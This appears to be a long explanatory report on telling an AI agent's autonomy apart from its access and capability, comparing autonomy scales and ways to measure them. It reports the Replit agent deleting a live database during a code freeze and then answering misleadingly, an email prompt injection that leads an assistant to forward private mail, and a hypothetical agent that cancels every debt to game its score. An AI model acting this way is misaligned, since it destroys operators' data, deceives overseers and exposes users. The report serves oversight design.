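# Measuring and Limiting an AI Agent's Autonomy Separately from Its Permissions

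## Autonomy, access and capability

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that pursues an objective by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages, running programs and changing records. Whoever deploys an agent decides what it can access, by giving it tools and credentials, and how much work it does before a person checks it. Computer security specialists have decades of practice in limiting access. Limits on how much an agent decides by itself are newer, and the security engineers, interface researchers and AI safety theorists working on them have not yet agreed on a vocabulary or a unit of measurement.

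In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a production database, the live kind that a running business depends on. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody should be changing anything, as Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recounts. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software founders. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, traces the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had hallucinated, adds that the agent then gave misleading responses instead of reporting what it had done, and files the case under "rogue agents". (His slides call the database Replit's own.)

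Calling the agent "rogue" draws attention to its behavior, but the deletion also required a credential that permitted it and a setup that ran the command without human approval. The freeze was only an instruction, which the agent was able to violate. An operator could fix this by removing the agent's write access to the live database, or by keeping the access and requiring a person to approve each destructive command before it runs. Removing access is the cleaner fix if the agent never needs to change live data. Many useful agents do need to, and their operators have to rely on something like required approval.

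### The basic terms

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a language model that is given tools, credentials and an objective, and then chooses its own actions. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a web browser or a payment function. A step is one action on the agent's environment, usually one tool call. Reasoning between calls, however long, does not count as a step because it changes nothing outside the agent.

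Access, or permissions, means the set of tools, data and actions that an agent is technically able and permitted to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five layers of access: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has picked, what it may put into the call (such as a recipient, file path or amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority it may pass on to a sub-agent.

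The classic rule for setting access is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and notes that it has remained a heuristic. The rule is harder to apply to agents because their value lies in flexible execution, as *Authorization Architectures* observes, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

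Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without human involvement, with its access held fixed. The Replit agent lacked a review point, which is a moment when a person can approve, change or stop the work before it continues. An unreviewed run is the series of steps between two review points.

Capability, finally, is how well an agent can perform tasks, whatever its permissions. People easily confuse it with autonomy, partly because the usual benchmarks score agents on completing tasks without human help. A high score shows how well the agent works on its own, but the developer still decides whether a person will intervene.

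### Same tools, different autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Since an agent can carry out only what its tools allow, "agency" in this sense is close to access.

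An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little access, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools has much more access, but it has little autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on.

They also sketch a case in which only autonomy varies. The same computer-using model, with the same tools on the same kind of machine, is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. In the most hands-on version, the user plans and conducts the research, while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. In a freer version, the agent drafts the research plan, works through it, and consults the user about which literature deserves a closer look. These examples illustrate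 the authors' five-level scale and have no measurements behind them, but they are enough to show that autonomy can change while the model and its tools stay the same.

Capability is also distinct from autonomy. An agent that does well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre agent can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence autonomy, and presumably it does, since people stop checking work that keeps turning out fine. But they claim that developers can set the two separately and that evaluators should measure them separately.

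In their definition, the "user" can be another AI, as when a chatbot calls on a specialist medical agent. An agent that constantly checks in with a supervising agent therefore has low autonomy, even if no person ever reads the exchange. If autonomy is measured by human involvement instead, the pair is highly autonomous. The definition also refers to design, which can differ from what happens. An operator who declares a code freeze intends the agent to have almost no freedom to change things. The Replit agent had plenty of freedom despite the freeze, which a measure based on the operator's intentions would have missed.

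### The grid

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn the distinction between autonomy and access into a grid for use in regulated settings such as public administration. One axis is autonomy, in levels adapted from Feng and colleagues. The other is access, which they call agency and define as what the system can perceive and affect with the tools and data available to it. The lowest level of access is a model that works only on text someone supplies. The next levels allow safe local tools with no outside connection, then read-only access to outside sources, then writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. The highest level allows writes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

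Safin and Balta put reversibility on the access axis because whether anyone can reverse a payment depends on the payment, not on who approved it. They also treat access as relative to the task, so a new tool adds to access only if it lets the agent do more in that task.

They mark four example configurations on the grid:

| Configuration | Access | Autonomy | Illustration | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
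| A. Baseline | Low | Low | A person supplies a document, gets a plain-language summary and carries it to the next system by hand | Negligible value as an agent |
| B. Supertool | High | Low | An operator triggers each step; the agent updates a database record or sends a formal notice | Highly viable, even under strict rules |
| C. Autonomous monitor | Read-only | High | The agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard | Viable, even under strict rules |
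| D. Transformative agent | High | High | The agent carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step | Most valuable in theory, hardest to deploy |

The Replit agent was in the corner marked D. Removing its write access would have moved it toward C, and requiring it to stop before each destructive command would have moved it toward B.

Safin and Balta call the axes orthogonal, which is true by definition because a developer can choose any combination of levels. They also argue that the axes are coupled in practice. The more an agent does unattended, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so it will complete its tasks reliably only if its access is limited to what the model can handle alone. The law imposes similar limits. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk applications, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts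 which data a system may use.

The paper draws the coupling as a set of curves joining configurations of equal "operational viability", and states that no formal relationship lies behind the curves. The coupling is therefore a judgment about which combinations of autonomy and access are sensible, based on reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector. Nobody has yet measured failure rates across these combinations. The reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but it also implies a problem for field measurement. If careful operators give high autonomy mostly to agents with narrow access, a simple comparison of incident records could make autonomous agents look safe when the low incident rate is due to their narrow access. Comparing agents with the same access avoids this mistake.

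### What different authors mean by "agency"

These sources use "agency" to mean different things. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines it as the scope of actions that a system has permission and means to take. It defines autonomy as how freely the system acts within that scope, including how it chooses between available actions and whether it needs approval. These definitions match the split between access and autonomy, and AWS repeats them more briefly in guidance for public-sector customers.

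AWS illustrates agency by contrasting an agent with none, which follows a workflow set by people, with an agent with full agency, which works out for itself how to reach a human-defined goal. The two differ in discretion, meaning how far the agent chooses its own tools, subgoals and order of work, and an agent's discretion can change while all its permissions stay the same.

The AWS matrix has four scopes, each of which gives agency and autonomy the same level (none, limited, high or full). AWS says that high agency can go with low autonomy, but none of its scopes has that combination. Its running example is a calendar assistant. In the second scope, the assistant finds a free slot, proposes it, and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In the third, it books the slot without asking. The assistant can write to the calendar in both cases, and the only change is that it no longer needs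 approval, yet AWS raises its agency from limited to high.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has used "agency" to cover both autonomy and access. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes agency as the ability to call functions and other systems, and attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. In one example, a malicious email could trick an assistant that summarizes a user's mail into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could limit the assistant's access by choosing a mail extension that only reads or by logging in with read-only rights, or limit its autonomy by requiring the user to review every draft and press "send".

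The "send" button is a borderline case, though. If the assistant can only save drafts, and the user sends them from her own mail program, the assistant lacks the access to send. If it calls a send function and the software holds the message until she approves, it has that access, subject to a review point. Her working day is much the same either way, but if someone switches the approval off, only the assistant with the send function will start sending messages on its own.

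In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a separate risk list for agents, which introduced the phrase "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, explains it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behavior adds no value. In both accounts, least agency limits autonomy and complements least privilege.

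*Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* (Velida) quotes one of the list's controls, which is headed "Least Agency and Least Privilege for Tools" but consists of permissions: scopes and maximum rates for each tool, approved network destinations, read-only database queries, and no sending rights for an email summarizer. Human confirmation of destructive actions comes under a different heading. A team that followed only the "least agency" control could implement it fully without changing the agent's autonomy.

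A second rule is still worth having. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* points out that least privilege assumes someone can know which actions a program needs when granting it access, whereas an agent chooses its tools, their order and their timing as it runs. Parisel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, arguing that agents can combine and amplify the permissions they hold.

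### Forty overdue invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to settle 40 overdue customer invoices. The agent has tools to read the ledger, send email, issue credit notes (which cancel part or all of what a customer owes) and run scripts. Its credentials stay the same throughout.

The company can apply least privilege to reduce the agent's permissions. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, so the script tool is an obvious one to remove. The company could also cap the size of a credit note. But some customers are owed a credit, and the agent can't settle their invoices unless it can issue one, so it must keep a permission that it could also use to do damage.

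Even careful access control leaves an agent some autonomy, because the permissions people can write in advance don't exactly match the actions the work turns out to need. The agent decides what to do where the two differ. If the company permitted exactly the right credit note for exactly the right customer, the agent would have nothing left to decide about credits, but the company would have to know the answer before the agent started. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* stresses that the authority a task requires can change as the work turns up new subgoals. Some newer systems derive narrow permissions from the wording of each task, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than anyone intended.

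Even when an agent's tools and credentials are fixed, it can vary in how many steps it takes without review, how far ahead it plans, how much discretion it has, and how hard it optimizes. Only the first directly concerns human involvement. The other three describe how much the agent decides on its own between reviews.

Suppose each invoice takes five steps: read the entry, run a script to check the balance, email the customer, read the ledger again, and close the matter with a credit note or a confirmation. A job of 40 invoices takes 200 steps. If a clerk approves every step, the longest unreviewed run is one step. If she reviews the work after each invoice, it is five steps, and if she only reads a report at the end, it is 200. The agent has the same permissions in all three arrangements, but only the last would allow a misreading of the ledger on the first invoice to spread to the other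 39.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. With a horizon of a week, a bookkeeping agent considers whether an email will get an invoice paid. With a horizon of a year, it can predict that customers who receive credits for paying late will learn to pay late, which makes it a better bookkeeper. But it can also find uses for things that would not help it within a week, such as a scheduled script that keeps emailing customers after the 40 invoices are closed. The leftover script is a side effect, which is a change to the world that the task did not call for.

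An agent has the least discretion if the company prescribes the procedure (a reminder, a second reminder after seven days, then a referral to the clerk) and the most if the agent is told only to settle the invoices. Agents that can choose their tools freely do not reliably pick the least privileged one that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a lower-privilege one would have worked. In the accounts office, an agent might run a script against the ledger when the ledger reader was enough.

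How hard the agent optimizes matters most when its goal is flawed. Suppose the company scores the agent by the number of invoices closed. The highest-scoring plan is to issue 40 credit notes for the full amounts, which closes every invoice within minutes but cancels all the money owed. The agent's permissions allow every step of this plan. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the highest-scoring way to achieve it. A mildly optimizing agent would more likely send reminders, collect most of the debts and leave a few invoices open. A strict procedure would also block the credit-note plan, but it would not make the agent optimize any less. An agent that may only write reminders can still search for the wording that gets the most invoices paid, and that wording may well be a threat the company would never have sent.

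## Scales that sort agents into autonomy levels

A clerk who approves each of the 200 steps gives the accounts agent far less autonomy than a clerk who only reads a report at the end. Engineers have tried to grade this difference since the 1970s, mostly with scales that run from a machine that does nothing by itself to one that needs no human involvement. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) sort three recent scales by whether they grade the tasks an agent performs, the role it plays toward its user, or the role it leaves to the user.

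A simple test of whether a scale grades autonomy is to give the agent a new tool or a better model and leave the review points where they were. The agent needs a person exactly as often as before, so its level should stay the same, but on several of the scales it changes.

### Ladders for vehicles and other machines

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance when a computer does part of the work. Their ladder has ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000 roughly as follows:

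1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

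The person has a review point at levels 5 and 6. From level 7 up, the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The ladder passes the check because a computer that waits for approval is at level 5 regardless of how many tools it has or how clever it is. But each level describes a single decision, so the ladder doesn't measure how long an agent runs without review. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has a shorter ladder of the same kind, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At its four levels, the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved.

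Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also replaced the single grade with four, one each for acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The accounts agent might score high on the first three and low on the last, because it reads the ledger and decides on a credit note by itself but needs a clerk's approval to issue one. Giving the agent a better model doesn't change any of the four grades, but changing its access can. If the company removes the agent's tool for reading the ledger, someone has to fetch the figures by hand, and the grade for acquiring information drops even though the review points are the same.

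The US standards institute NIST developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) in the 2000s. It scores a robot's independence from people, the complexity of its missions and the difficulty of its environment. A robot with better software or an extra sensor can take on harder missions in rougher terrain while its operator intervenes as often as before. ALFUS correctly leaves that robot's independence score unchanged and raises the other two. Merging the three scores into one overall level hides this distinction.

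The best-known scale is J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which regulators of self-driving cars use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single automated system helps. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

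The steps of this ladder measure different things. From level 1 to level 2, the car gains control of more functions, which is a change in access. From level 2 to level 4, the driver's duties shrink, which is a change in autonomy. From level 4 to level 5, the car can handle more conditions, which is a change in capability rather than autonomy, because the driver has nothing to do at either level while the car is driving. A car can therefore move up the ladder through a change in access or capability. This may be acceptable for carmakers, because all three tend to change together in a new model, but the operator of a software agent can change any one of them in an afternoon.

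### Ladders for AI agents

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) mainly grades progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, but it includes a separate scale for autonomy. Level 0 has no AI. A "tool" (level 1) automates mundane subtasks while a person controls the whole task. A "consultant" (2) does substantial work, but only when asked. A "collaborator" (3) works out goals and tasks with the person as an equal. An "expert" (4) leads the interaction and takes feedback, and an "agent" (5) is fully autonomous.

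In their account, better models "unlock" the higher levels, but the designer still chooses the level, and the best choice may be lower than the highest available. A better model or a new tool therefore doesn't change the level unless someone uses it to give the AI a different role. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not its own capacity for self-direction. That is not a drawback for an operator, who controls the deployment and has to decide how closely to supervise it.

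Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role:

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion.
- **Collaborator (L2).** Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any moment.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. She can request changes but may have no way to take over.
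- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants her to sign off on a consequential action.
- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

The difference between L3 and L4 can be subtle. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

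The levels are designed not to depend on an agent's access or capability, but this separation is incomplete in practice. The authors note that a new tool for changing a database widens the range of situations in which an agent may seek approval. Their proposed "assisted evaluation", which looks for the least help an agent needs to pass a task, would also make the level depend partly on capability. A level based on an agent's design can also fail to match its behavior. Using public releases and demos as of June 2025, the authors placed Replit's agent at L3, where the agent consults its user. A month later, the agent deleted SaaStr's database without anyone's approval.

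Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to agents in general. A system at A.0 can act only as its principal (the person or system it works for) dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself, and at A.2 it can do a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does all tasks without oversight.

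They score an agent's power over its surroundings separately, as "efficacy", which depends on its tools and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy and Claude gets E.3, because AlphaGo can't change anything outside a game of Go. Scoring efficacy separately removes most of the effect of access from the autonomy score, though a new tool can still raise that score by letting the agent finish a task it previously couldn't. Capability still counts towards autonomy, because the levels describe what a system *can* do independently, and the authors expect advanced reasoning to increase autonomy significantly. With a better model, the accounts agent could reach a higher autonomy level even if the clerk still approved every step.

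*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls, meaning which instructions run and in what order. In a "simple processor", the program prints the model's output and nothing else depends on it. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. In a "tool call", the model picks a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and whether to continue, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

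This scale ranks agents by how much discretion they have. It does not include review points, so an agent that waits for approval before every step ranks as high as one that never waits. Putting a better model in the same program does not change the agent's level, but adding a tool that runs whatever code the model writes moves the agent to the highest level.

Some authors deal with the overlap between autonomy and capability by grading both. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) observes that definitions of autonomy generally mean either the absence of human oversight or the ability to act in a complex environment, and sets up separate levels for supervision and for capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, do something similar for approving agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their capability levels run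 from C1, a model that returns results when called, to C5, a system able to run entire operations. Their levels of allowed autonomy describe what remains for people to do:

- **A1, "hands on".** A person carries out the task and calls the agent for parts of it.
- **A2, "instructions on".** The agent advises, and people take all the actions.
- **A3, "eyes on".** The agent acts under supervision. A person must approve its actions, unless they are reversible or the company has some other way to limit the damage.
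- **A4, "mind on".** People set goals and constraints in advance and don't supervise the steps.
- **A5, "mind off".** People set only policies.

Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the allowed autonomy level, and then choose a level at or below the cap according to the risk. Both of the deployed systems in the paper run one level below their cap. One can find and repair gaps in drilling-sensor data by itself (C4) but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, is capable of C3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The two cases show that a company can set autonomy separately from capability, but not that doing so prevents accidents, because the paper reports no comparison of outcomes.

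A better model raises the cap but doesn't change the allowed level. The allowed level is less cleanly separated from access. An agent at A2 takes no actions, so a company that removed every tool its agent uses to change things would move it from A3 to A2 without changing the review points.

### The accounts agent on six ladders

Suppose the accounts agent plans its own work and writes the scripts it runs. Its tools and model are the same in all three columns below, and only the clerk's involvement differs. The placements are judgments, and some are debatable.

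| Ladder | Clerk approves every step | Clerk reviews each finished invoice | Clerk reads a report at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 (expert) | 4 (expert) | 5 (agent) |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 (operator) | L3 (consultant) | L5 (observer) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
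| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 |

An agent that can't take a step without the clerk's approval is at the bottom of one scale and the top of another. Even the bottom level, L1, is an awkward fit, because an L1 user plans the work as well as approving actions, whereas this clerk approves actions that the agent has planned. Going by who plans, the agent belongs at L3 or L4. The five user roles combine planning and approval in one number, but for this agent the two criteria give different levels.

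Sheridan and Verplank's ladder gives a five-step run and a 200-step run the same level. On Zheng and colleagues' ladder, the middle column depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. The company can probably cancel a credit note, but it can't unsend an email.

If the company removes the script tool, only Mitchell and colleagues' row changes, to "multi-step agent". If it installs a better model, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's row is likely to change. Readers therefore learn little from a statement such as "our agent runs at level 4" unless they know which scale the speaker is using.

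### Objections to levels

Autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. The step from L1 to L2 may not equal the step from L4 to L5, so a company with ten agents at L1 and ten at L5 can't sensibly report an average of L3. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches numbers to its levels. One level requires, among other things, an autonomy score of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks and the use of at least three tools with 60% success when conditions shift mildly. Such thresholds help assessors agree on an agent's level, but the gaps between levels remain arbitrary. This level's thresholds also mix autonomy with access (the number of tools) and capability (the success rate). Still, many rules need only the order of the levels. For example, a company can forbid agents above L3 to make payments without knowing how much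 more autonomous L4 is.

One system can also operate at several levels at once. The accounts agent might read the ledger freely, send an email unless the clerk vetoes it within an hour, and issue a credit note only with her approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the emails are at level 6 and the credit notes at level 5, so the agent as a whole has no single level. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, assumes this and advises engineers to ask what level each task deserves and what verification would justify it. If the whole agent needs a single number, the highest level among its hard-to-undo actions is more useful than an average, which could hide one dangerous permission among many harmless ones.

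The most thorough criticism of autonomy levels is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon them. The Board's task force had reviewed many studies of levels funded by the department and judged that using levels led to bad designs. The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, also concluded that the military was using too little autonomy.

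According to the task force, developers had treated the levels as a roadmap, with each level as the machine's next milestone. They neglected the operator, and the resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. The task force blamed a misreading of Sheridan's work. His levels described how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission, and later readers took them as grades for whole vehicles. But a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of labor between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission.

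The Board proposed that designers instead examine which decisions a system supports at each level of command, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what trade-offs the design makes, such as giving up resilience in surprising situations for better performance in expected ones.

The task force based this critique on its observation of military programs, mostly for uncrewed vehicles, and the critique is strongest against using levels as a development plan. The newer scales address part of it. Morris and colleagues criticize the older taxonomies as "computer-centric" and define their own levels by how people and AI interact, and the five user roles also take the operator into account. But neither scale accounts for how the division of labor varies by function and over time. Assigning a level to one kind of action at one stage of the work would avoid this problem, and it would be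 close to what Sheridan intended. The Board's three angles may well produce better designs, but they don't rank anything, so a security team that has to set an upper limit on autonomy still needs some kind of scale.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues use their scale to argue that nobody should build agents at its highest level. They reviewed research and product marketing, listed values such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and judged how the benefits and risks for each change as people hand over control. They conclude that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency, but increases the risks to privacy, safety and security.

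Their argument is mainly about agents that can write and run their own code. When an agent can't do this, developers control which code it can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that creates new code can open security holes the developers didn't foresee, and might override the controls meant to stop it. The underlying models are also inaccurate and inconsistent, and their errors compound over many steps. The authors find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy to weigh against these harms. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. Some proponents reply that AGI would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. The authors answer that people should keep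 some control over AGI too.

How convincing this argument is depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and the paper defines it in two ways. In the table of levels, any agent that creates and executes code qualifies, so the argument would rule out a coding assistant even if a programmer reviews every change it makes. In the text, the term covers only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The argument is much stronger against those systems, because people keep control through the constraints. Other authors use the term differently. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at their top level can determine when to consult people, whereas an L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has no way to consult them.

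Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make two exceptions. The first is work in which a person's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, for instance because the information is too complex for her to follow. An agent doing such work is hard to control, since a person who can't follow the work will also struggle to notice when to press the off switch. The second is a closed environment, such as a simulation or a sandbox (an isolated computer system), where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. They write that careful development may be justified there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

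A closed environment limits access, so this is the trade-off between access and autonomy that Safin and Balta describe. It works only while the agent stays contained, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report concern among safety researchers that highly capable agents could escape. The results are also of little use until someone applies them outside the sandbox. The accounts agent could work through all 40 invoices unsupervised on a copy of the ledger, using simulated emails and credit notes. The customers would still owe the money, and a clerk would have to decide which of the agent's actions to repeat in the real accounts.

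## Measuring autonomy from code, tests and usage records

Feng and colleagues placed Replit's agent at L3 based on public releases and demos, which are weak evidence of how an agent will behave in someone's live database. Better evidence can come from the agent's source code, tests in which a helper is available, or records of real use. All three methods are workable, but each tends to measure access or capability along with autonomy.

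### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent from its orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the language model, its tools and its user. Nobody has to run the agent, so the method is cheap, can't do any damage, and works before deployment. Raters grade two attributes of "impact" (what the agent's actions could bring about) and three of "oversight" (how people can monitor and direct it):

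| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | A container, which shields the host machine | Internet and host machine |
| Oversight: orchestration | Developer fixes the sequence of exchanges | Flexible, but with a maximum length | Flexible, with no maximum |
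| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Actions and environment measure access. If the accounts agent gains a tool that runs code, its actions grade rises even though the clerk approves exactly as many steps as before. Orchestration partly measures discretion and partly how long a run can get, since a cap on exchanges eventually forces the system to stop. Observability covers what people can find out, which they need to know before they can step in but which doesn't ensure that they will. Only the human-in-the-loop attribute measures autonomy directly. Cihon and colleagues say they want to measure "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and by that definition the impact half measures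 something else. The impact half still belongs in a risk assessment, which is what they want the scores for.

As a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. Much of the work was looking up settings. One determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Others determine whether its code runs in a container and how many rounds a conversation among agents may last. Seven of the ten applications never consult the user, and eight can run arbitrary code.

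Two of the ten show why the attributes need to stay separate. GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code, with access to both the internet and the host machine. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only preset tools and works inside a container. If someone graded each attribute from 1 to 3 and added up the grades, GPT-Academic would get 12 and AutoTx 11, so the agent that always asks would come out as the more autonomous one. (The paper doesn't add them up.)

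The raters agreed fairly well. Their Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 overall. It was 0.65 for the human-in-the-loop attribute, which is the only one that directly measures autonomy and is among the easiest to rate consistently. Agreement was lowest for the actions attribute, at 0.30, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

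Consistent ratings can still be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for input may continue after a delay if its developer has also configured an automatic reply. In a nested system, one agent may talk to the user while many others work with no human input. The paper describes two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which only one sub-agent consults a person. Yet Dream Team has the highest grade for the human-in-the-loop attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, which suggests that a single grade can't describe such a system.

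Code also reveals little about how much work an agent does between consultations. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They leave the question open because the answer may depend on which actions require approval. Two agents with identical code can also differ in practice if one agent's model asks many more questions than the other's. Code inspection is most useful for finding out which review points exist.

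### Testing with a helper on standby

Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as a reasonable preliminary check that misses the interaction between user and agent. Their alternative, assisted evaluation, gives the agent a set of benchmark tasks and a helper, who may be a person or another AI. The evaluator chooses a pass mark, T, and proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent works without help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is an L5 agent.
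2. If it falls short, the helper offers the kind of involvement typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and keeps a log.
3. If it still falls short, the helper adds L3 involvement, such as advice and preferences, and then continues down the levels.
4. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator assigns a level from the log of that round.

An L1 agent needs all five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level she expects and move up or down from there.

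Suppose T is 90%, or 36 of the 40 overdue invoices. The accounts agent settles 24 correctly by itself, 31 when the clerk can approve and reject actions, and 37 when she also answers questions about the customers, so it is an L3 agent. The company then installs a better model, which settles 38 without help. The agent becomes L5, although nobody has changed its review points and it may still consult the clerk whenever she is there. The procedure seems to measure capability, because an agent that can finish alone gets the top level however its developers designed it to consult.

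The objection is right about agents that carry on when nobody answers, but not about an agent whose software holds every step until somebody clicks "approve". However capable it is, that agent makes no progress in the first round, and it passes in the second, when the helper starts approving its steps. The procedure therefore detects that the agent depends on people, but it assigns L4, the second-highest level, to an agent that can't do anything on its own. Meanwhile, a weak agent that never asks for help can end up at L2 because the helper had to rescue it.

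The problem arises because the proposal is meant to measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but the rounds find the minimum involvement it *needs* to pass. An evaluator could measure requests more directly by keeping the helper available throughout, giving her a fixed rule for answering, and reporting the number of requests separately from the success rate.

The minimum is still worth knowing because it can matter more for risk than the number of requests. It resembles the capability assessment that ExxonMobil's reviewers use as a cap on allowed autonomy. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn its own revenue unaided with one that fails alone but would succeed if a user gave a simple approval. The two pose similar risks because approval is easy to give, but a count of requests would make the second look much safer than it is.

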